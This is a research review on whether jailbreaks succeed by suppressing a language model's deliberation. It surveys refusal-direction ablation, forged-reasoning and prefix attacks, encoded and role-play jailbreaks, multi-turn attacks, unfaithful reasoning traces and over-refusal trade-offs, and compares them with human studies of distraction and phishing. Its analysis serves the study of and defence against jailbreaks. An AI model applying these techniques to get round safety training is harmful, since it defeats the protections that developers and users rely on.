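# Jailbreaks that suppress a model's deliberation: the evidence, the counterexamples and the defences

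## How models refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as one for help with weapons, fraud or malware. One explanation is that many jailbreaks work by keeping the model from deliberating about a request it would refuse if it did, much as a fraudster hurries or distracts a victim. To judge that explanation, readers need to know how a model produces an answer, where in the process refusal arises, and how researchers measure it.

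### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model processes the user's request, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and the answer so far as one stream of text. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

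The first words of an answer therefore become input for the rest of it, so an answer that opens with an apology will probably go on to decline, and one that opens by agreeing will probably go on to help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, observed this effect when it traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku during one jailbreak (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). Once the model had begun a sentence of the harmful answer, internal features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence, although other features already indicated that it should refuse. It refused at the start of the next sentence. This is a single case, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

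A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. In the same work, Claude had candidate rhymes active before it began the second line of a couplet, and when the researchers suppressed the planned word, the line ended on a different rhyming word. A refusal can also be largely determined before the model writes anything, and much of the research on refusal looks for the decision at that point.

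### How developers train refusal

After its first stage of training, a model can continue text but has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards. The simplest way is to train the model to imitate examples of refusals to harmful requests. In preference training, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. The common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a variant called constitutional AI, a model does much of the scoring against a written list of principles. Many developers then add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to refuse the attacks that worked.

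All of this training gives a model a tendency to refuse, learned from a finite set of cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that it remains hard to specify the wanted behaviour precisely enough for a model to show it reliably across real uses. They add that human feedback can be inconsistent or systematically flawed, and that attackers routinely find inputs that adversarial training did not cover. There is also evidence that the training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness known as shallow safety alignment.

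Trained refusal is only one of the safeguards on a commercial model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists it separately from monitoring, where a second model screens requests or answers and blocks the unsafe ones. When a commercial service declines a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model refused or a monitor intervened, so the clearest findings about refusal itself come from models that researchers can run on their own machines.

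### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as a direct attack, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get round restrictions on what the model will produce. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in something the model will read while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it, and the model may obey because nothing in its input firmly separates the recruiter's instructions from the applicant's text. In this kind of attack the user is often the victim, and the planted instruction need not ask for anything a model would normally refuse, as with approving a CV.

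People use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" loosely. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, which would cover both. NIST points out that the techniques also overlap, since a planted instruction may use a jailbreak to override the rules the model is working under. The distinction matters for refusal because resisting a jailbreak requires the model to recognise that the request is harmful, while resisting a planted instruction requires it to recognise that the request does not come from the person it serves.

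### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model starts its answer straight away. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate thinking, called the reasoning trace, and then answers. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, so everything in it conditions what follows. Many services let the user or developer set the thinking effort, meaning how much of this thinking the model does. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which describes a setting that controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it responds, but does not specify how closely the setting controls the length of the visible trace.

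Developers had good reason to expect thinking to improve safety. Anthropic notes that extended thinking often gives better answers, and telling a disguised harmful request from an innocent one partly requires working out what the text asks for. A chat model has to do that before its first word or not at all. A reasoning model can restate the request, notice its purpose and compare it with the rules, and the result is already written down when the answer begins. Some developers train models directly to consult written safety policies in their reasoning traces, a method called deliberative alignment.

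A trace may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic gave Claude a hard mathematics problem and a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, inventing steps that led to that answer. A trace that discusses safety is evidence that the model weighed the request, but it does not prove that this determined its response.

### Two error rates

A model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. It is easy to get a perfect score on one measure by doing badly on the other. For example, a program that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model that complies with 5% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of harmless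 ones is far more useful, despite its slightly higher attack success rate. If a paper reports only that a defence lowered the attack success rate, the defence may simply have made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

The numbers also depend on how refusals are identified. Early studies searched for stock apologies. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) checked that method against their own reading of 50 answers from a reasoning model. The phrase search recognised every compliant answer but only 36% of the refusals, whereas a purpose-built classifier recognised 88% of the compliant answers and 84% of the refusals. Relying on the phrase search would have made the model look much easier to jailbreak than it was.

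The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues estimate that an attacker with ten tries succeeds at prompt injection about half the time, based on figures that developers reported for models released up to July 2025. The rate for a single try would be lower, so results from papers that count attempts differently are not directly comparable.

### The refusal direction

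Most of what researchers know about refusal inside a model starts from measuring its activations. As the model processes a token, each layer in turn updates a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and these numbers are the activations. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space can correspond to something the model represents, such as a text's sentiment or language.

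Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that belongs to refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens that come after the user's text and before the answer. Then they took the difference of the averages:

*refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests*

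This gives one candidate for every layer and token position. They tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one that was best at stopping refusal when removed and causing it when added.

Removing the direction means subtracting every activation's component along it. This sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate for Qwen 7B was 79% with the direction removed, against 7% for the intact model. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, giving the reason that yoga could be dangerous.

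Removing the direction barely changed the models' general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge without the direction and 79.9% with it, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell somewhat across the models. Refusal therefore sits in a fairly small and separable part of what these models compute. The results were less clear for the Llama-2 models. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 80% of the harmful requests without its default system prompt, but with only 23% when it had the prompt.

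Arditi and colleagues used the same measurement to study a jailbreak. They took one string of characters that made Qwen 1.8B comply and appended it to 128 harmful requests. The strength of the refusal direction dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The components that normally write the refusal signal had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This result covers one string on one small model, and the paper presents it as preliminary. The paper also leaves open what the direction represents, since it is named for its effect and might equally stand for "harm" or "danger".

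### Recognising harm and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the answer. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the last formatting token they resembled those for accepted requests. So the model seems to encode harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal slightly later.

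Resemblance alone could mislead, since a model might accept a harmful request because it had misjudged it as harmless. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested whether models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at no, even though the same push makes a model refuse the request when no question follows it. This is the best evidence that the two directions are distinct, and it means that a model can refuse a request it internally represents as harmless, or comply with one it represents as harmful.

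The choice of which requests to compare therefore matters too. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes the same difference of averages, but between requests the model refused and requests it did not refuse, which ties the direction more closely to the model's behaviour.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too incomplete to answer and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, and some were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect, increasing both refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the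 refusal. Strengthening a model's refusal signal to make it safer therefore involves a trade-off between the two error rates.

A model's activations contain plenty of information about harm before the answer starts. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a simple statistical readout of the activations at the last token of the prompt told ten kinds of harmful request apart with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first block of the network already gave 0.90, so much of the signal may be little more than topic and vocabulary. The readout also does not show that the model uses these categories to decide whether to refuse.

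Different jailbreaks appear to affect the harm and refusal signals differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three families of attack, before the model began its answer. Attacks that assign the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Attacks that disguise the request as computer code lowered both. Attacks that reword the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the refusal direction alone determines whether a model refuses. In all three cases, the harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, though more weakly for the code attacks. The paper suggests that by then the model was too far into its answer to switch to refusing.

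Most of these results concern models that answer without reasoning first. Removing the refusal direction also works on reasoning models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, removing it from Qwen3-14B gave an attack success rate of 91%. But the reasoning trace also affects whether a model refuses, and Yang and colleagues measured how much. They took 100 harmful requests that a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 refused, and pushed the model's activations away from refusal under different conditions.

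| Push away from refusal | Reasoning trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | The model's own | 0% |
| Yes | The model's own, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh under the push | 94% |
| No | Copied from the run under the push | 48% |

Pushing the model's activations toward compliance produced a compliance rate of 70%, but only 39% when the model was given a reasoning trace written under normal conditions. A trace written under the push had the opposite effect, and it turned almost half of the refusals into compliance even when the activations were left alone. Yang and colleagues noticed that the normal traces they looked at dwelt on ethical reasons and the altered ones left them out, but they did not test whether those passages made the difference, and they studied only one model. If the pattern holds more widely, a reasoning model's thinking is part of how it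 refuses, and an attacker who can shape that thinking has a second way to jailbreak the model.

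## The claim, and how suppressing a check differs from fooling it

The explanation that many jailbreaks keep a model from deliberating combines three premises:

1. The model would refuse the request if it considered it.
2. Considering the request takes processing that an input can prevent or weaken.
3. The jailbreak succeeds because it prevents or weakens that processing.

If a model complies with a harmful request when nobody is attacking it and it has plenty of room to think, it would not have refused on reflection. To exclude such cases, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why safety training fails, built its test set of 317 harmful requests only from ones that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer when asked directly. This precaution matters because the four models examined in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026)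 refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of plainly worded harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. At the low end of that range, most requests needed no jailbreak.

The premise that an input can weaken a model's consideration of a request would be false if refusal worked like a fixed reflex. The model would then refuse at the same rate whatever other work came with the request and however early it had to commit to an answer. Arditi and colleagues weakened a small model's refusal signal with a string of characters, which is some evidence that refusal is not a fixed reflex.

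The last premise concerns a particular attack, and people often infer it from the attack's success alone. It is false if the model considers the request fully and complies anyway, or if restoring the missing deliberation does not change the success rate. Even if a model is easy to distract, a particular attack may succeed without distracting it.

### Deliberation without a written trace

Deliberation here means processing between request and answer that weighs whether to comply and can change the outcome. An ordinary chat model writes no reasoning trace, so its deliberation has to happen in the layers of the network.

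The model uses roughly the same computation on every token, and no input can make it skip those layers, so an attack can only change what they compute. In a forum post, Hoffend (2025) tracked a measure of harm recognition through the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B. For plainly harmful requests, the signal peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%. The post covers one model and uses Hoffend's own measure, but a signal that forms and then fades is roughly what interrupted deliberation would look like in a model that writes no reasoning trace.

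Two learned associations, one favouring refusal and one favouring compliance, could also produce the same rise and fall without anything that compares reasons. When a reader questioned their use of the word "refusal", Zhao and colleagues replied that their refusal direction may elicit only the words of a refusal. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer. The claim about jailbreaks needs only a modest sense of deliberation, in which the processing responds to what the user asks for and interfering with that processing changes whether the model complies.

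Psychologists' terms "fast" (intuitive) and "slow" (effortful) thinking are mostly just labels when applied to chat models and reasoning models. The same network writes the reasoning trace and the answer, with about the same computation per token, so there is no separate slow system for an attacker to switch off. But a model that writes a trace takes more steps before the first word of its answer, and each step can use the results of earlier ones. If changing only those steps changes how often the model refuses, then "slow" refers to something measurable. The experiment in which Yang and colleagues swapped one reasoning trace for another suggests that it does, for one small model.

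### Seven ways past a check

Suppose a theatre tells its ticket collector to turn away anyone without a ticket for the evening show. There are several ways to get in without one, and each has a counterpart in jailbreaks.

| Explanation | What happens to the safety check | At the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | It does not run, or something cuts it short | The doors open early and people walk in before the collector arrives |
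| Crowding out | It runs, but other work weakens its hold on the answer | The collector notices a wrong date while giving directions and answering the phone, and waves the visitor through |
| Deception | It runs on a false picture of the request | A visitor shows a good forgery |
| Forged reasoning | It gives way to inserted text that the model treats as its own earlier thinking | A visitor writes "party of four, already checked" in the collector's notebook |
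| Loophole | It runs correctly, but the rules do not cover the request | A visitor with an afternoon ticket stays seated for the evening show |
| Inability to decode | It runs on text whose meaning the model has not worked out | The collector cannot read the language on the ticket and lets the visitor pass |
| Compliance despite recognised harm | It identifies the harm, and the model complies anyway | The collector sees that a friend has no ticket and lets the friend in |

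Forged reasoning resembles deception, but it misleads the model about its own earlier work. The model may then treat the matter as settled and never examine the request. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who wrote a passage by its style, and that fabricated reasoning raised attack success against frontier models from near zero to 60%.

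When a jailbreak exploits a loophole in the rules, further deliberation under the same rules leads to the same answer, so the rules have to change. Encoding a request so that the model cannot read it is of limited use as a jailbreak, because the model cannot usefully answer it either. Wei and colleagues saw this when they sent encoded requests to two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 3% of them and an unclear one to 91%, while the more capable GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 34%. An encoded request is dangerous when the model decodes it well enough to answer but does not apply its safety training to the decoded text.

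Published taxonomies usually sort jailbreaks in other ways. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups them by technique into seven families, and puts attacks that overload the model in a different family from attacks that feign urgency. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides them by how much access the attacker has to the model's internals. These groupings help people who build detectors, but they don't predict whether more deliberation would stop an attack. Overload and feigned urgency might both cut a check short, and two attacks from the same family might work for different reasons.

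The seven explanations may overlap inside the model too. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, used one class of jailbreaks to compute a direction in a model's activations, then used that direction to make other classes less effective. They suggest that different kinds of jailbreak may work through a similar internal mechanism.

### The rescue test

Suppression and deception can produce the same success rate, but they respond differently when somebody forces the check to run. The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that the safety check runs, and *c* the chance that it catches the request if it does. The model refuses only when both happen, so:

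*attack success = 1 − pc*

| Illustrative case | *p* | *c* | Success | Success with the check forced (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.9 | 0.95 | 14.5% | 5% |
| Suppression | 0.2 | 0.95 | 81% | 5% |
| Deception | 0.9 | 0.15 | 86.5% | 85% |

If the check runs with probability *p* and catches the request with probability *c* when it runs, forcing it to run lowers the attack's success rate from 1 − *pc* to 1 − *c*, a drop of *c*(1 − *p*). The drop is 76 percentage points for suppression and 1.5 for deception. It is large only if the check seldom ran under the attack and usually catches the request when it does run.

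This gives a rescue test, which keeps the attack in place, makes the model consider the request, and measures how far the attack's success rate falls. Under these ideal conditions, the result gives both *c* and *p*. If the success rate falls from 81% to 5%, then *c* is 0.95, and *p* is 0.19 divided by 0.95, or 0.2.

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested this with harmful requests in altered script or spelling. On average, ten open models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script but only 25.4% of the same requests in Latin letters. The models could often work out the meaning. In a multiple-choice test that gave it no opportunity to refuse, Qwen3-4B identified 78.5% of the Latin-letter requests, compared with 25% for guessing. It refused only 5% of them when they were presented as ordinary requests.

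Bin Safi then had five models decode each request and respond to their own decoding. Refusal rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting. For Gemma-3-4B on Hindi requests in Latin letters, refusal rose from 34% to 86%. By the formula, those figures give a *c* of 0.86 and a *p* of about 0.4. The model could decode the requests but didn't until asked, so "inability to decode" is the wrong name for a case like this.

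In the same experiment, 1 − *pc* measures non-refusal and greatly overstates the attack's success, because most of the lost refusals were not replaced by harmful answers. On average, 64.2% of responses to the Latin-letter Arabic requests were off topic, and specific, usable harmful content appeared in no more than 4.5% of responses for any combination of model and rewriting. Forcing the check also changed its input. Refusal recovered more where the models decoded the requests more accurately, and a mistaken decoding could turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

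Averaging *p* and *c* across requests can also give the wrong success rate. Suppose half of all requests are so blatant that the check always runs and always catches them, while the other half are so subtle that it never runs and would miss them anyway. Then *p* and *c* both average 0.5, so the formula predicts 75% success, falling to 50% when the check is forced. The true figure is 50% in both conditions. An attack can also lower *p* and *c* at once. The code disguises that Chua and colleagues measured weakened both the harm signal and the refusal signal.

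The formula also assumes that a model refuses whenever its check catches something. If *a* is the chance that the model refuses once it has recognised harm, the attack's success rate becomes 1 − *pca*. With *p* at 0.9, *c* at 0.95 and *a* at 0.2, the attack succeeds 82.9% of the time, and forcing the check only lowers that to 81%. A model that complies despite recognising harm therefore fails the rescue test, as a deceived model does. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to find out separately whether the model recognised the harm, by asking it or by reading its activations.

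*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that fixes the opening of the answer. A monitor that read the harm signal inside a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, caught 100% of the attacked harmful requests with no false alarms. At the best settings, strengthening that signal brought refusal of harmful requests back to between 71% and 83%, but the model then also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. A test of whether an intervention restores refusal therefore needs harmless requests as a control. It also needs a control in which the model does an equal amount of unrelated thinking, to show that any improvement comes from considering the request rather than from the added text alone.

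### Role-play and long conversations

Role-play could fit several of the seven explanations. An invented setting might mislead the model about what the user wants, occupy it with staying in character, or weaken refusal without weakening its recognition of harm. Chowdhury and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and measured how much of the model's internal difference between them remained inside a role-play. On their scale, 1 means the difference is as strong as for plain requests.

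For requests that the models refused when asked plainly but not in role-play, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer began. When the models still refused in role-play, the score just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. For most models, the role-play prompts also lacked a standard system message that the plain prompts had, but Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern without that message in either condition.

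These scores count against deception as the main explanation, because the models still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. But the distinction had lost most of its strength by the time it could affect the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) with those recorded without the fictional scenario. Harmful compliance on held-out requests fell by 56.2 percentage points.

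That is good evidence that the scenario acts through these components, at least in this model. It does not show whether the scenario crowds out the check or makes recognised harm count for less in the answer. Broader edits aimed at undoing the scenario's effect also raised refusal of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so they did more than restore a lost judgement.

Attacks spread over many turns raise a different difficulty, because each message can look innocent. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that by the end of such a conversation, a model's activations on the harmful answer were closer to its activations on harmless text than to those on harmful text. The paper's tentative explanation is that no single turn contains enough explicit harm to trigger refusal.

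Whether this is deception or suppression depends on what the check should examine. A check of the latest message may run every time and find little wrong, while a check of the whole conversation may never run. Asking the model to state what the whole conversation has produced, and then to decide whether to continue, would help distinguish the two. If the model still found nothing wrong, deception would be the better explanation.

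An attack can also change category partway through. In the jailbreak that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the disguised input kept the model from recognising the dangerous subject until it had written the key word, according to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The attack worked at first because the model failed to decode the input, and then because the unfinished sentence suppressed the refusal.

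### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to two problems with how developers train models. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can set the first two aims against safety. The second is mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can handle some inputs on which it never learned to refuse.

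They tested 30 methods, including controls, on 32 harmful requests drawn largely from the developers' own safety evaluations. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. Both models are long out of date, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between versions of an attack remain useful. Two attacks that made a refusal an unlikely continuation of the prompt succeeded against GPT-4 on 7 and 8 of the 32 requests (22% and 25%). When the researchers changed the wording to remove that effect, the attacks succeeded on 2 and 0 requests (6% and 0%).

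The competing-objectives theory explains jailbreaks by conflicting pressures from training. It is consistent with suppression when an attack fixes the opening of the answer before the model has weighed the request, because the pressure to continue plausibly then works against refusing. It is equally consistent with a model that weighs the request fully, recognises the harm and complies anyway because it puts helpfulness first. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether the model considers the conflict before it answers.

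Mismatched generalisation fits suppression less well, because a check that never learned to respond to an unusual kind of input can fail even when nothing interrupts it. More deliberation may still help if it converts the request into a form that safety training covered, as decoding did in Bin Safi's experiment. It will help less if the kind of harm is new to the model, because the deliberation then has the same gap as the check. Wei and colleagues also classify attacks that surround a request with unrelated instructions as mismatched generalisation. That classification is debatable, because these attacks could plausibly work by crowding out. The attacks succeeded on 44% of requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3.

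Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play. A check can therefore catch an attack by its form rather than by what it requests, so a high *c* on familiar attacks is weak evidence that the check will catch unfamiliar ones.

Researchers still use both ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two ideas as a prominent hypothesis, but says researchers do not yet understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

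Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect. Forcing a model to deliberate is one way to do this, because the model then uses its own reading and reasoning ability to decide whether to help. But deliberation cannot give the model a reason to refuse that it did not learn in training.

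## What load, distraction and urgency do to human scrutiny

The comparison between jailbreaks and fraud depends on the claim that people who are busy, distracted or hurried check less carefully, and so agree to things they would otherwise turn down. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim for about fifty years. Evidence still supports much of it, but one of its best-known demonstrations has replicated poorly, and fraud victims report thinking harder about the offer than non-victims do.

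Cognitive load is mental work that competes with the task at hand, such as holding a list of digits in memory while reading an email. Time pressure is a limit on how long a person has to decide. Urgency in a fraudster's message is only a claim that time is short, and a reader can ignore a demand to reply by tonight and take longer to decide. Researchers can impose load or time pressure and measure the effect, but the effect of urgent wording is harder to isolate because the same sentence often also contains a threat or an offer.

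### Distraction and persuasion

In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) distracted people while they listened to a persuasive message. Distraction made people agree more when the arguments were easy to rebut and less when the arguments were strong. The usual explanation is that people silently object to poor arguments and think of support for good ones, and distraction reduces both.

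Distraction therefore helps a persuader only when the listener would otherwise have thought of objections. This applies to most fraudsters, because questioning tends to expose the flaws in their stories. By the same reasoning, a distracted customer should be less persuaded by a bank's sound warning about the fraud.

Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, studied what people rely on when they cannot think an argument through. In the first of three experiments, 83 students wrote a letter about a happy or an infuriating experience and then drank Coke or bitter tonic water, which put them in a good or a bad mood. They then read a newsletter with strong or weak arguments for new university exams. Some of them read it while a loud recording of two students getting acquainted played.

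Across the experiments, distracted participants were more likely to base their attitude to the exams on their mood. That attitude then influenced how likely and desirable they thought the exams' consequences were, so their apparent reasons partly came after their conclusion. When participants had more time to think about the message, distraction no longer changed how much the quality of the arguments mattered, and mood mattered less. This is close to a rescue test in people, because restoring the opportunity to think restored the judgement. However, the participants were giving opinions about exams, with no money at risk and nobody trying to cheat them.

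### Acting on statements marked false

A more radical theory holds that people believe whatever they understand, at least for a moment, and that rejecting a statement is a second step that takes effort. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues took the idea from Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. If Spinoza's view is right, load could suppress scrutiny very directly, because a person interrupted before rejecting a statement would go on believing it.

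In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the supposed meanings of Hopi words, such as that a *tica* is a fox, each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone interrupted participants and they had to respond to it quickly. They later correctly recalled 55% of the true statements as true without the interruption and 58% with it. For false statements, correct recall fell from 55% to 35%.

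*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) then tested whether the effect extends to decisions. In the first experiment, 35 participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which red type marked the false statements. These statements made one crime look worse and the other more excusable. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while reading the false statements.

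Yudkowsky (2007) reports the recommended prison terms in *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, a blog post about the study. All readers knew which statements were false. Those without the digit task recommended an average of 6.03 years when the false statements excused the crime and 7.03 years when they made it seem worse. Those doing the digit task recommended 5.83 years in the first case and nearly twice as long in the second. A third experiment replaced the digit task with time pressure and asked participants how much they liked a college student. Participants in a hurry also relied on the false information.

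The experiments measured prison sentences, liking and memory. The idea that people believe first and disbelieve second is an interpretation of those measurements, and *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) proposed another. In this account, learning that a *tica* is not a fox tells a person little about what it is, so they can remember the fact only by storing the original statement with a mental note that it is false. A person who is interrupted can easily lose that note. Learning that somebody is not a liberal is different, because it suggests what they are instead, which is easy to remember.

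Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students faces paired with statements, some of which would be informative if false and some of which would not. Interruption made the students worse at remembering which statements were false, but only when the falsehoods were uninformative. The researchers point out that Gilbert and colleagues had deliberately chosen uninformative falsehoods for the 1993 study so that readers could not turn a false statement into its opposite.

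In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement about a person and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. After reading that somebody expects things to turn out for the best, they might see "optimist". They recognised such words in 626 milliseconds on average when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they had not yet learned which it was. If people believed every statement by default, the times for true and undetermined statements should have been about the same. The samples are small, but the pattern suggests that people can hold a statement in mind without accepting it.

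Later work narrowed the theory further. *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2019) describes an experiment in which the effect appeared for statements that participants knew little about, such as that toothpaste contains sulfur, but not for those they could judge from firm knowledge, such as that soft soap is edible. In another study, load made people answer "true" more often when they had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer "unsure", so some of the apparent belief may have been guessing.

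Nadarevic and Erdfelder then ran their own test of the Spinozan account. If only false statements need a mental note, as the account holds, load should impair memory for the label "false" but not for "true". With 65 participants and trivia statements, load impaired memory for both labels. With nonsense statements like Gilbert's, it impaired memory only for "true", the opposite of the prediction.

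*The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) is the closest repetition of the sentencing study. In the first experiment, 74 students listened to crime reports in which one voice told the truth and another told falsehoods, and half the students also counted forms of a French verb. In the second, 43 students read the reports on a screen, as in the original study. The falsehoods influenced judgements in both experiments, but load did not significantly increase their influence in either. In the first, the gap between the harsher and the more lenient judgements was 0.48 standard deviations with the counting task and 0.57 without it.

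The second experiment is less decisive. The gap was 1.35 standard deviations under load and 1.00 without it, but the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect of load. Participants under load also got only about 18% of the digit-task trials right, so some may have given up on the task and read normally. But they remembered fewer statements correctly than the undistracted group, which suggests the task took up some of their attention.

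Even the undistracted participants in both experiments let statements they knew were false affect their judgement. Pantazi and colleagues note that many of the original analyses never directly tested whether undistracted people were swayed. A study that only compares distracted people with undistracted people can leave readers thinking that attention removes the effect when it may only reduce it.

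Other findings about load have also failed to replicate. Kessler and Meier (2014) found a large effect of cognitive load on charitable giving, then failed to reproduce it with the same protocol and participant pool. A single load experiment with a striking result, including the one about prison sentences, is therefore weak evidence.

### Phishing and the goal of checking

Phishing emails are a better match for the jailbreak problem than crime reports, because the reader has to notice the deception without being told about it and then refuse to hand over passwords, personal information or money. People also usually read these emails in the middle of other work.

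*Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two online experiments in which participants judged emails while doing a memory task. Nearly 1,000 people took part, according to a university news article, *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025). A heavier memory load made participants less accurate at telling phishing from legitimate messages. A short reminder that some messages might be phishing improved their performance and reduced the harm from the load.

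Lu and colleagues explain this with memory-for-goals theory, which treats an intention as a kind of memory. The most active of several competing goals controls what a person does, and a goal fades if nothing has brought it to mind recently. Someone answering a long run of work emails has the goal of clearing the inbox. They may know how to inspect a sender's address, but they won't use that knowledge unless something reminds them to check. On this account, load mainly affects whether people start checking, and a reminder works by prompting them to start.

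The accuracy figures fit the explanation that people under load do not think to check, but they do not establish it. Nobody observed this happening, and load could also make people worse at checking once they begin. The one-sentence reminder is the best evidence for the explanation, since it probably would not have helped much if busy people lacked the mental capacity to check. However, it did not remove the whole effect of load, so some loss of capacity remains possible. The reminder could also have raised detection just by making people suspicious of everything.

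People fell more easily for emails that offered prizes or perks, and the reminder helped most with these. They scrutinised emails that threatened a penalty or a locked account more closely, even without a reminder. A warning that an account will close tonight puts the reader under time pressure, which should weaken scrutiny, but it also looks like a threat, which may increase it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the reader and the message.

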